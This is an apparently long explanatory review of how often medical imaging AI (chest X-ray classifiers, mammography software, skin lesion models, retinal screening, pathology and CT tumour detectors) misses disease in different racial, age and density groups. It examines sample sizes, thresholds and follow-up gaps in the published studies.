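Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of nine publicly available encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) for each of 13 findings, for a total of 117 models. Each model used one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive images in separate validation data. The statistical tests resampled patients instead of images.

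These models detect named findings, so the false positive rate has its ordinary meaning, the share of images without a finding that the model wrongly flags as having it. Race data were available for the Boston and Stanford hospitals.

| Race differences within one hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
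| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

False alarms clearly differed by race, but miss rates, the relevant measure of underdiagnosis, did not differ significantly within either hospital. The study therefore does not prove a racial gap in missed diagnoses.

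Groups with lower false positive rates did tend to have more missed findings, though. In Boston, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice the 29 or so that chance alone would produce. Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. At Stanford, where the race data had no Hispanic group, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest sensitivity in 69. The difference was largest among Boston patients under 40. The median model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false positive rates of 13% and 28%.

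A 20-point gap in sensitivity would be serious if it were real, and it probably fell short of statistical significance mainly because there were too few sick patients. The Boston test set had 552 Hispanic patients. If 5% of them, about 28 people, had a given finding, a miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. For the other 524, a false positive rate of 20% would have a margin of only 3 or 4 points. A difference in false positive rates can therefore be statistically significant in the same data where an equally large difference in miss rates is not.

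Combining all abnormalities gives many more sick patients to compare. Lotfinia and colleagues cite an analysis by Sutariya and Petersen of a single "no finding" model in the Boston data, with one X-ray per patient. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not. For this label, specificity is the share of abnormal images that the model does not label "no finding", so miss rates also differed significantly. This result supports the 2021 finding for "any abnormality", although the same doubts about labels and disease mix apply.

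Changing the encoder made little difference to the racial gap in false positives. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders in different ways, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and also tested an untrained one with random weights. The median racial gap in false positive rate within hospitals was 9.6 points with the race-balanced encoders, 9.3 with the random one and 9.2 with the public ones. So the gap doesn't depend on what an encoder learned beforehand. It could still come from the classifier, which always learned from the same kind of labels, or from real differences between the patients.

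Age was different because, within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, so moving a threshold wouldn't be enough to make those models work equally well. AUROC also differed significantly by insurance in 59 models, but none of these differences remained when the researchers compared patients of similar age. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the images from people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and 28% of those from people on Medicaid. This doesn't overturn the earlier result for Medicaid patients, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already left Medicare out of that comparison on account of age.

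The finding of equal ranking also has limits. In Boston, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap typically had to reach about 0.082 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in ranking. All 117 models used frozen encoders, whereas commercial developers usually train the whole network. A clinic might also choose a very different threshold. Both hospitals with data on race are in the United States. Two of the encoders were trained on most of the test images, but excluding those encoders did not change the main result.

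### What remains in dispute

Studies on both sides of the dispute found that a single threshold gives different error rates for different racial groups in the Boston and Stanford data, usually with more misses in groups that have fewer false alarms. The evidence is stronger for the differences in false alarms than for the differences in misses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pointed out that adjusting thresholds could easily equalize underdiagnosis but might widen the gaps in false alarms.

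Researchers still disagree about why some groups get lower scores. Differences in disease mix and age explain much of the gap for "any abnormality" but little of the gap for fluid around the lungs. The network may also be using race as a clue to prevalence, and if doctors have underdiagnosed a group, the network has learned the wrong prevalence for that group. Lowering the group's threshold would find more of its recorded cases but wouldn't show how many cases are missing from the records.

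Training and testing more models on the same labels can't settle that question. Bernhardt and colleagues called for new labels. A useful set would need many sick patients from each racial group, with diagnoses from CT scans or later outcomes as well as fresh readings of the X-rays. The only comparison by race here that used fresh readings covered 666 Stanford images, about three dozen of them from Black patients.

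## Miss rates in AI breast cancer screening

Breast screening offers better evidence on missed disease than chest X-rays do, because programmes invite the same women back and most missed cancers are eventually found. Researchers have tested commercial AI on hundreds of thousands of mammograms. Some followed women with normal results to see who later developed cancer. Others counted only the cancers that screening found, so their data omit the cancers it missed.

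### What the software misses over three years

The most complete count comes from Kelly and colleagues, who evaluated Google's mammography software in the NHS. They ran it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services and counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed in the next 39 months, including those that turned up at the following routine screen. Several of the researchers work for Google. The published rates imply these numbers:

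| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by the software | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen itself | 876 | about 800 | 9% |
| Between screens | 336 | about 84 | 75% |
| At the next screen | 789 | about 198 | 75% |
| **Total** | **2,001** | **about 1,082** | **46%** |

The first human reader missed 56% of the same 2,001 cancers, and the software flagged about 200 more than the reader did. The software also raised false alarms for slightly more healthy women, 5.7% compared with the reader's 4.8%. Both miss rates are high partly because many of the cancers diagnosed later, like many of the Norwegian interval cancers, were probably not visible at the first screen.

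These figures also count a cancer as detected when the software marked the wrong part of the breast. At two of the services, specialists had outlined where each tumour was. The companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, reports that the software flagged 27% of the interval cancers there but marked the right spot in only 16%.

The companion study also tested what happens when humans make the final decision. In British screening, a pair of readers often arbitrates by looking at a mammogram again and deciding whether to recall the woman. The researchers had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London centres. Some cases came from ordinary double reading, and in others the software had replaced the second reader.

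| Share of cancers recalled | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers, before arbitration | 15% | 32% |
| Interval cancers, after arbitration | 6% | 9% |
| Next-screen cancers, before arbitration | 13% | 34% |
| Next-screen cancers, after arbitration | 6% | 8% |
| **All cancers, after arbitration** | **48.0%** | **49.2%** |

Most of the software's advantage disappeared at arbitration, and the remaining 1.2 points could be due to chance. The readers overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. They often had good reason, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the location was known. They also correctly overruled about three quarters of its false alarms. An audit should therefore measure each group's miss rate both before and after arbitration, because readers could introduce a gap that wasn't in the software's output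 if they overrule it more often for one group of women.

### No worse than the reader, but not equal

Both NHS studies looked for differences by age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and breast density, and neither found a notable problem. But both compared the software with human readers within each group, as described earlier. Kelly and colleagues plot the software's sensitivity for each group but don't test whether it differs between groups.

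In two of the study's groups, the software failed even the comparison with the first reader, which allowed its sensitivity to be up to 5 percentage points lower. Neither failure is strong evidence of harm. In the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, the software's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of 21.

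Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points in a group requires roughly 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. That is about right for the sensitivity of about 91% they found for screen-detected cancers. At the 54% they measured with full follow-up, the same precision requires about 380 cancers, and measuring the difference between two groups that precisely requires about 760 in each. Their 2,001 cancers would be enough if split evenly between two groups, but Britain's ethnic minorities are much smaller than half the population.

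The companion study has the same problem. Black women made up 9% of its participants. If cancer was as common among them as among the other participants, they had about 65 cancers, and the margin of error on their miss rate is 12 percentage points either way. The largest shortfall by ethnicity was among women whose ethnicity the NHS had not recorded. In that group, sensitivity was 6 percentage points lower with AI than with two human readers, with a confidence interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

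ARIES, a study of 306,839 mammograms from three English centres, has published answers to both questions. Oberije and colleagues, most of whom worked for the software's developers, simulated a workflow in which a commercial product acts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first, and a human steps in when it doesn't. The AI workflow passed the non-inferiority test in every group. These are the miss rates for the cancers on record:

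| Group | Two human readers | With AI as second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Less dense breasts | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| Dense breasts | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| Aged 60 or over | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| Under 60 | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| White | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| Non-White | 7.4% | 8.9% |

With or without AI, women with dense breasts were about twice as likely as other women to have a cancer missed, so the AI workflow passed the test with a gap of about 10 percentage points. The AI workflow also missed slightly more cancers in every group than the workflow without AI, partly because the simulation used past decisions and could not count a cancer as detected by the software if human readers had not recalled the woman.

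The test was also fairly lenient because it allowed sensitivity to fall by 5% of its original value. A workflow could have raised the miss rate for White women from 8.7% to 13.3%, an increase of about half, and still passed.

The comparison by ethnicity is the weakest part of ARIES. It comes entirely from the London centre, which recorded 158 interval cancers among 189,257 mammograms, or 0.8 per 1,000. Kelly and colleagues found that local screening databases can omit interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate, and counted 2.9 per 1,000. If the London centre's true rate was also 2.9 per 1,000, about 390 interval cancers are missing from its records and its miss rate under double reading was about 24% instead of 8%. Oberije and colleagues acknowledge that follow-up was incomplete for the later years, but consider it good enough to compare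 subgroups. That holds only if the missing cancers are spread evenly between White and non-White women. More than two thirds of the interval cancers may be missing, so an auditor can conclude almost nothing from a difference of 1 or 2 points in the recorded rates.

ARIES also reports that the software, working alone, flagged an average of 41.2% of the interval cancers across the three centres. The figure ranged from 33.3% to 46.8% across centres and subgroups, and was highest for dense breasts. This percentage covers only cancers that human readers had already missed, and they miss more in dense tissue, so it does not show that the software works best in dense breasts. Even if every flag had led to a diagnosis, the miss rate for dense breasts would have fallen from 20.6% to about 11%, still above the miss rate of human readers alone in less dense breasts.

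### A gap between Black and White women in Atlanta

Few of the NHS cancers were in Black women, but an American dataset has far more. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested a product from the South Korean company Lunit on 163,449 screening examinations at Emory University's hospitals. Lunit helped fund the study, and several of its employees took part. At the commercial threshold, the software found 73% of 1,368 cancers, compared with 86% in the study behind its US clearance.

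| Group | Cancers | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 619 | 23% | 20% to 27% |
| Black | 653 | 29% | 26% to 33% |
| Asian | 61 | 31% | 19% to 43% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 27 | 30% | 13% to 48% |
| Extremely dense breasts | 51 | 38% | 24% to 51% |

Brown-Mulry and colleagues describe performance as robust across demographic groups and report no statistically significant difference by race. Their AUROCs support this, at 0.91 for Black women and 0.92 for White women, but their miss rates do not. The two groups' intervals overlap, but the difference between their miss rates is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 11 and a p-value of about 0.01. Correcting for several comparisons would weaken this result, and it is sensitive to rounding in the published rates. Still, it is the clearest sign of a racial gap in missed cancers in any of these studies, and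 the paper's summary does not mention it.

Black and White women had the same false positive rate, 7%, so the gap doesn't look like a simple threshold problem. It may reflect a different mix of cancers, since the software missed 17% of invasive cancers and 45% of non-invasive ones, which are still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. To explain the whole gap, the non-invasive share would have to be about 21 percentage points higher among Black women than among White women. The published results don't break the cancers down by both race and type, so an auditor would need to ask for that table. Only 4% of the patients in the software's training data were Black, while 46% of the examinations at Emory were of Black women. That difference could matter, but earlier experiments showed that a group's share of the training data is a poor guide to how well software works for that group.

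The study's miss rate covers only the 1,368 cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it measures the share of those cancers that the software would have missed. Brown-Mulry and colleagues separately analysed 105 interval cancers, of which the software flagged 33. Including these raises the overall miss rate from 27% to 30%. If the software flagged the same share of interval cancers in each race, the gap between Black and White women would narrow from 6 percentage points to about 5. The 105 include only cancers that appeared within 12 months of a normal result at the same hospitals, and women who left the Emory system dropped out of the analysis.

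Earlier American work on race looked at false positives. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial product on tomosynthesis examinations of women without cancer and found more false positives among Black women than among White women. Because the sample included no cancers, they could not measure misses. A group with more false positives can even have fewer missed diagnoses, as happened in the chest X-ray studies.

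### Why a detection rate cannot show who was missed

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), the largest American study of AI in everyday use, gives no miss rates. The study, called ASSURE, compared 370,692 examinations done before five practices adopted AI with 208,891 done afterwards. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist passed a mammogram that the software had given a high score, a specialist reviewed it, which happened in 8% of cases. Employees of the vendor, DeepHealth, ran the study, and the two outside researchers are consultants to the company.

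The number of cancers found rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations. The relative increase was similar across groups, from 20.4% for Black women to 22.7% for women with dense breasts. Louis and colleagues call the benefit equitable, but state that they lacked the follow-up to report sensitivity or false negative rates.

A detection rate depends on how common the disease is as well as on how much of it the test catches:

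cancers found per 1,000 = cancers present per 1,000 × (1 − miss rate)

Nobody in the study knew how many cancers were present. After the change, the practices found 6.88 cancers per 1,000 examinations in White women and 5.38 in Black women. The table shows two situations that would both produce those results, and only its first row contains real data.

| | White women | Black women, if cancer is less common | Black women, if more are missed |
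|---|---|---|---|
| Found per 1,000 | 6.88 | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| Present per 1,000 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| **Miss rate** | **15%** | **15%** | **30%** |

Louis and colleagues attribute the lower rate in Black and Hispanic women to a lower reported incidence of breast cancer. That is plausible, but underdiagnosis in any group also makes its reported incidence lower than its true incidence.

The gap in miss rates between two groups can grow even when AI increases detection by the same relative amount in both. Suppose that radiologists found 70% of cancers in group A and 60% in group B before AI, and that AI raises detection by a relative 20% in each group. Sensitivity rises to 84% and 72%, so miss rates fall from 30% and 40% to 16% and 28%, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 12 percentage points. A person with cancer in group B was a third more likely to be missed than one in group A before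 AI, and is three quarters more likely to be missed with it.

The increases may not be equal. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 40% for Black women and from 1% to 47% for Hispanic women, so the close agreement between the point estimates is partly luck. Other changes at the practices may also have contributed to the increases, because the study compared two periods instead of assigning women at random. Adjusting for age, race, breast density and radiologist gave similar results, however.

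In ASSURE, the practices recalled about 4 more White women, 6 or 7 more Black women and 14 more Hispanic women for each additional cancer found. These ratios are imprecise, but they suggest that the extra follow-up, including false alarms, was not spread evenly across the groups.

### A randomised trial with two years of follow-up

The strongest evidence that AI reduces missed cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026) reports the results.

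| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Miss rate** | **19.5%** | **26.2%** |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial's main question was whether screening with AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screens. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Any increase was therefore likely to be below the trial's preset limit of 20%, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

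The difference in miss rates was statistically significant even though the number of missed cancers may not have changed, because the rate's denominator also includes cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 338 screen-detected and 82 interval cancers with AI, against 262 and 93 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet 420 were diagnosed with AI and 355 without, so AI must have found some cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden beyond the two years of follow-up. If AI had found the 76 extra cancers at screening and left the interval cancers at 93, the miss rate would still have fallen to about 22%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancer at screening, and a smaller part from fewer cancers appearing afterwards. Finding the extra cancers early may save some lives, but some of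 them may be overdiagnosis.

Gommers and colleagues found a similar improvement across age and density groups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Their miss rate therefore fell from 40% to about 29%, while the rate for all women fell from 26% to about 20%. Even with AI, screening missed a larger share of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts. Few women have breasts this dense, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

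MASAI did not record race, so it can't show whether Sweden's ethnic minorities benefited equally. Even with that data, comparing interval cancer rates between ethnic groups would not have been enough, because a lower rate per 1,000 women could simply mean that a group has less cancer. The rate can be used to compare the two arms of a trial because randomisation makes cancer about equally common in both.

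### The cancers that AI tends to miss

When studies can't compare groups directly, the types of cancer that software misses can suggest who is at risk of a missed diagnosis. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a 2025 study led by Sung Eun Song of Korea University. Her team ran commercial software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers, and counted a cancer as found only if the software marked the right place. The software missed 14% of the cancers, and these were more often small, low-grade, in dense tissue or in unusual parts of the breast. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers visible enough to act on, although radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed.

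The miss rate was highest for tumours with hormone receptors, which make up about 70% of breast cancers. Song told RSNA that triple-negative tumours are easier to see on a mammogram because they tend to form more of a mass. The 23 cancers listed in the section on causes suggest the opposite, but the Korean study includes nearly 50 times as many and deserves much more weight. If its finding is right, the higher share of triple-negative cancers among Black women should slightly lower the software's miss rate for them, and can't explain the gap at Emory. The finding also suggests that many of the cancers the software misses are slower-growing, so a delay does less harm.

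Dense tissue is the most consistent risk factor across these studies. In the newest large analysis, Marthe Larsen and colleagues in Norway tested the software Transpara on 200,000 screening examinations from eight centres. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*, half the images came from Siemens and half from Hologic machines, and the women had 1,235 screen-detected and 368 interval cancers. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* (2026) reports that as density increased, the software ranked patients less accurately and interval cancers became more common.

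Between 33% and 41% of the women with interval cancers had received the software's highest risk score. That share looks closer to an upper limit on how much AI could reduce interval cancers, although DenseBreast-info, a patient education group, concludes that it is a minimum. In the London arbitration study, AI and a human reader together flagged 32% of interval cancers, but only 9% were still flagged after the readers had made their decision. Some of the flags will also have been on the wrong part of the breast.

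Larsen's team also used the software to measure breast density, and its measurements varied between manufacturers and between the two breasts of the same woman. An auditor who compares miss rates by density should measure density the same way for everyone, to avoid mistaking differences between machines for differences between women.

Mammography machines can also cause gaps in miss rates, for the reasons given in the section on causes. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images Google used to train its software, but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme.

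### What the next trials would need

Prospective trials are the obvious way to fill the gap in evidence on ethnicity. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* says that EDITH, a British trial of AI in NHS breast screening, could build on its findings. In such a trial, researchers can observe what readers do when the software's advice affects real patients, which they can't do in studies of old mammograms.

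Sample size will still be a problem. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software alongside live screening for about two months, without letting it affect any decisions. They included 9,266 women, who had 73 cancers among them. If 9% of those women were Black, as in the London study, they would have had about 6 or 7 of the cancers. By the earlier calculation, distinguishing a miss rate of 15% from one of 20% requires about 151,000 screened women in each group. If one group makes up 9% of participants, the trial would need about 1.7 million women.

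No single trial is likely to be that large, so researchers will probably have to pool several. They can do that only if the trials record ethnicity in the same categories, follow women for the same length of time and publish the number of cancers found and missed in each group. Kelly and colleagues call on the NHS programme to collect ethnicity more reliably. That would cost far less than another trial, and without reliable ethnicity records even a very large trial could not compare miss rates between ethnic groups.

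## Miss rates in skin, eye, pathology and triage systems

Breast screening studies can include hundreds or thousands of cancers. Studies of most other diagnostic AI include far fewer sick people in each demographic group, and some widely quoted gaps in miss rates come from one or two scans.

### Skin cancer on dark skin

Diverse Dermatology Images is a small test set of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. To build it, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, searched ten years of Stanford records for Black patients who had had a skin lesion biopsied. They then matched each lesion on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II), as far as possible with the same diagnosis and from a patient of the same sex and similar age. A gap between the groups is therefore unlikely to come from a different mix of disease. Photo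 quality also did not differ significantly between the groups.

They tested three models that sort lesions into harmless and malignant, each at the threshold its developers would have used. For two of the models, the published sensitivities imply these counts:

| Model | Cancers missed, light skin | 95% interval | Cancers missed, dark skin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 29 of 49 (59%) | 45% to 72% | 42 of 48 (88%) | 75% to 94% |
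| DeepDerm | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% to 45% | 37 of 48 (77%) | 63% to 87% |

Both differences are statistically significant, DeepDerm's highly so. The third model, trained on the public HAM10000 collection, missed 96% of cancers overall, compared with 32% on its own test images. Its sensitivity was poor in every group, so its miss rates were nearly equal, but it was useless at that threshold.

DeepDerm has both faults described in the section on causes. Its AUROC was 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, where it ranked lesions no better than chance. Its scores were also lower on dark skin. The published figures imply that it flagged about 63% of harmless lesions on light skin and 32% on dark skin. A lower threshold for dark skin would find more cancers, but with an AUROC of 0.50, finding 69% of them would mean flagging roughly 69% of harmless lesions too.

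ModelDerm's figures need more caution. Daneshjou and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.27 on dark skin, but a model that finds 6 of 48 cancers can't score above 0.22, so the two figures can't come from the same set of predictions. When they excluded uncommon diseases, ModelDerm missed 59% of cancers on light skin and 72% on dark skin, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. DeepDerm's gap remained, at 29% and 69%. Developers trained ModelDerm on data from white and Asian patients, and the other two models mostly on data from white patients.

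The version published in *Science Advances*, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), adds that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Their errors can affect training labels as well as patients, because dermatologists often label training images without a biopsy. Further training of the AI models on the diverse images closed the gap between light and dark skin. By then the collection had grown to 656 images of 78 diseases, according to *DDI-CoCo* (2024), but most of the added images showed intermediate skin types, and the light and dark groups still had 208 and 207 images.

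Clinicians had found all these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. The test therefore leaves out melanomas that were never biopsied, and if clinicians overlook more of these on dark skin, the images make that group's care look better than it is.

More recent studies also found worse performance on darker skin, though they measured misses less directly. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that the AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* tested Google's Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot that accepts images, on the same Stanford images and found that it identified malignant lesions less accurately in skin types V and VI than in lighter skin.

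### A skin cancer device on the market

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into a skin lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer a patient. It is meant for lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious, so its miss rate excludes cancers that the doctor did not suspect.

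The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc.* (2024), reports a main study of 1,005 patients with 1,579 lesions. The device missed 4.5% of cancers and flagged 79% of harmless lesions. A threshold that low limits how many cancers the device can miss in any group, but it leads to many unnecessary referrals. Doctors also don't always follow the device. In one supporting study, primary care doctors missed 18% of cancers on their own and about 9% with its help.

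Medical Device Network's *DermaSensor's skin cancer detection device works on different skin tones* reports the company's own sensitivity figures, 96% in 729 patients with lighter skin and 92% in 276 with darker skin. The article describes the variation as minimal, but the device missed 8% of cancers on darker skin, twice the 4% it missed on lighter skin. The figures don't include the number of cancers in each group, so we can't tell whether that difference is real. If the darker group had 25 cancers and the device missed two, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from 2% to 25%.

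One might expect some gap because melanin can interfere with the light signal and the developers trained the device on very few dark-skinned patients. Of the 1,067 people in the table describing the training data, eight had skin type V and three had type VI, though skin type was missing for about a third. The developers included more in the tuning data, where 70 of 438 people had type V or VI.

The label warns that there is less evidence on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and tells doctors to base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients mainly on clinical concern. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA also required the manufacturer to test the device further after it went on sale. The National Brain Tumor Society's trial listings include a *DermaSensor Postmarket Surveillance Study*, designed to measure the sensitivity of the device and of doctors on lesions that might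 be melanoma. That study could provide a comparison by skin type if it includes enough melanomas on dark skin.

### Why rare melanoma limits the evidence

Recruiting enough people with melanoma to compare miss rates may be very hard. The earlier calculation found that a study needs 73 sick people in each group to distinguish a miss rate of 15% from one of 35%. Suppose melanoma accounts for 2% of suspicious lesions on light skin and 0.1% of those on dark skin (both figures are invented). A study would need about 3,650 lesions on light skin to find 73 melanomas, and about 73,000 on dark skin.

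Researchers usually have only a handful of melanomas in darker skin to test on. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology for Darker Skin* reviews a test of ChatGPT-4o by Patel Housley and colleagues. The model's sensitivity for melanoma was 100% in skin types I and II, 29% in types III and IV and 43% in types V and VI. The review calls performance in darker skin significantly lower. But the confidence intervals (57% to 100%, 8% to 64% and 16% to 75%) match those for detecting 5 of 5 melanomas, 2 of 7 and 3 of 7. On those counts, the difference between the lightest and darkest groups has a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

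Pooling archived melanomas from many hospitals would provide more cases. Counting all skin cancers together, as the Stanford study did, also provides more cases, but it can hide a problem detecting melanoma, generally the skin cancer for which delay matters most.

Grouping patients by skin type adds uncertainty. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned how valid and repeatable the Fitzpatrick scale is for testing fairness. Random errors in classifying skin type tend to shrink the measured gap between groups, as errors in recorded race do.

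### Eye screening and images the software cannot read

Software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease sometimes returns no result because the image is too dark, blurred or incomplete. Researchers often exclude these patients when calculating the miss rate, so someone with sight-threatening disease and an unreadable photograph is not counted as a missed case, even though nobody has diagnosed the disease.

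What happens next decides whether the failure does harm. If the clinic sends every such patient to an eye specialist, an unreadable image works like a positive result. If the patient never gets another examination, it works like a miss. Let u be the share of sick people whose images are unreadable, m the miss rate among the rest, and r the share of patients with unreadable images who do get examined. The share of sick people who leave the programme undiagnosed is then

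(1 − u) × m + u × (1 − r)

In this invented example, the software has the same miss rate on readable images in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people with unreadable images (u) | 4% | 15% |
| Miss rate on readable images (m) | 10% | 10% |
| Unreadable cases later examined (r) | 80% | 50% |
| **Sick people left undiagnosed** | **10.4%** | **16.0%** |

An audit that dropped unreadable images could show equal miss rates even if some groups had more unreadable images than others. Such differences are plausible, especially by age, because older people more often have cataracts and small pupils, which make the retina hard to photograph. Advanced diabetic eye disease can also cause bleeding that clouds the view, so people with unreadable images may be sicker than average.

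The trial behind IDx-DR's approval, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The software returned a result for 819 of 852 participants. Of the 198 with disease that needed attention, it missed 25, or 13%. If the 33 people without a result were sick as often as the others, about eight more had the disease, and with no follow-up the share left undiagnosed would have been 16%. It would have been about 19% if half of them were sick. (The product's instructions call for referral in such cases, so these are upper estimates for a clinic that follows them.)

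Comparing groups takes more cases than trials of this size provide. A group that made up a quarter of the sick participants would have about 50 cases, and its miss rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. In the smaller retinopathy study from earlier sections, the software found all 25 patients who needed referral, but 25 cases are too few to estimate any one group's miss rate reliably. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* also tested glaucoma models on 3,000 people, but only 422 of them were Black and 244 Asian. If half of each group had glaucoma, a miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5 points for Black patients and 7 for Asian patients.

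An eye-screening audit should report, for each group, how many people had unreadable images, how many of those people completed another examination, and the miss rate with and without the people whose images were unreadable.

### Pathology slides

In *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, Vaidya and colleagues (2024) compared how well models that read digital scans of tissue slides performed in Black and white patients. With common modelling methods, the AUROC was 3 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients in distinguishing types of breast cancer, 10.9 points lower in distinguishing types of lung cancer, and 16 points lower in predicting IDH1 mutations in brain tumours.

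These are gaps in how well the models rank cases, unlike most of the racial gaps in the chest X-ray studies, so changing a threshold can't remove them. However, the models were classifying already diagnosed tumours. An error means the wrong subtype or mutation, which could lead to the wrong treatment, but the patient would still know about the cancer. The results therefore don't measure missed cancer diagnoses.

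Vaidya and colleagues also tried foundation models, large networks that learn general features from many unlabelled slides before being trained for a particular task. These models narrowed the gaps more than adding bias-correction methods to weaker models did, but some disparity remained. In the chest X-ray results, by contrast, changing the encoder made little difference to racial gaps in false alarms. Better features can help when the software ranks one group's images badly, but they do much less for a gap that arises at the threshold.

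### Pancreatic tumours on CT

*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tumour-detection models on 85,355 abdominal CT scans from six collections. It concludes that racial disparities are "severe and systemic", and reports that most of the leading models had close to zero sensitivity for Black and Pacific Islander patients. The racial comparison behind this conclusion is tiny, so the finding is less well established than the size of the benchmark suggests.

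It comes from Merlin, a collection from Stanford. Eight of the 12 models found none of the tumours in Black patients, and the other four found 50%. Among Pacific Islanders, every model found either none or 100%. The published sensitivities, specificities and F1 scores together imply these counts:

| Group in Merlin | Scans with a tumour | Scans without |
|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | 457 |
| Asian | 11 | 109 |
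| Black | 2 | 69 |
| Pacific Islander | 1 | 16 |

MedNeXt, the most accurate model overall, detected 40% of tumours in White patients. If it had the same detection rate in Black patients, it would still miss both of two tumours 36% of the time. The agreement among models adds little evidence of a difference between the groups, because all 12 were tested on the same two scans, and one or both tumours may have been hard to detect.

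The gap was reversed in another collection from the same benchmark. In scans from the eastern United States, MedNeXt missed 45% of tumours in Black patients and 57% in White patients. Those rates imply only 20 scans with tumours from Black patients and 126 from White patients, so the 95% interval for the miss rate in Black patients runs from about 26% to 66%. Together, the two collections don't show whether the software misses tumours more often in Black or White patients.

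The evidence on age is much better. In the eastern collection, MedNeXt missed 58% of tumours in patients aged 20 to 40 and 30% in those over 80. The rates imply 96 scans with tumours in the younger group and 162 in the older, so the 28-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if many patients had two scans each. All 12 models had higher miss rates in the younger group. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger patients' smaller organs and thinner structures make tumours harder to separate from normal tissue. They also claim that leading models fail completely in patients under 20, but this is based on two scans, and several other models found both tumours.

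How the hospital takes the scan can matter even more. In a Californian collection, MedNeXt missed 29% of tumours on scans taken as an injected contrast dye reached the veins, and 86% on scans without dye. A group that more often gets scans without dye, perhaps because of kidney disease, could have a much higher miss rate for that reason alone.

The labels are also a concern. For collections without expert outlines of the tumours, two automatic models proposed the labels. Radiologists reviewed the scans on which the models disagreed and a sample of about 5% of those accepted automatically. A tumour that both models missed could therefore be recorded as absent. If one group's tumours are harder for software in general to detect, this procedure would leave some of that group's misses out of the count.

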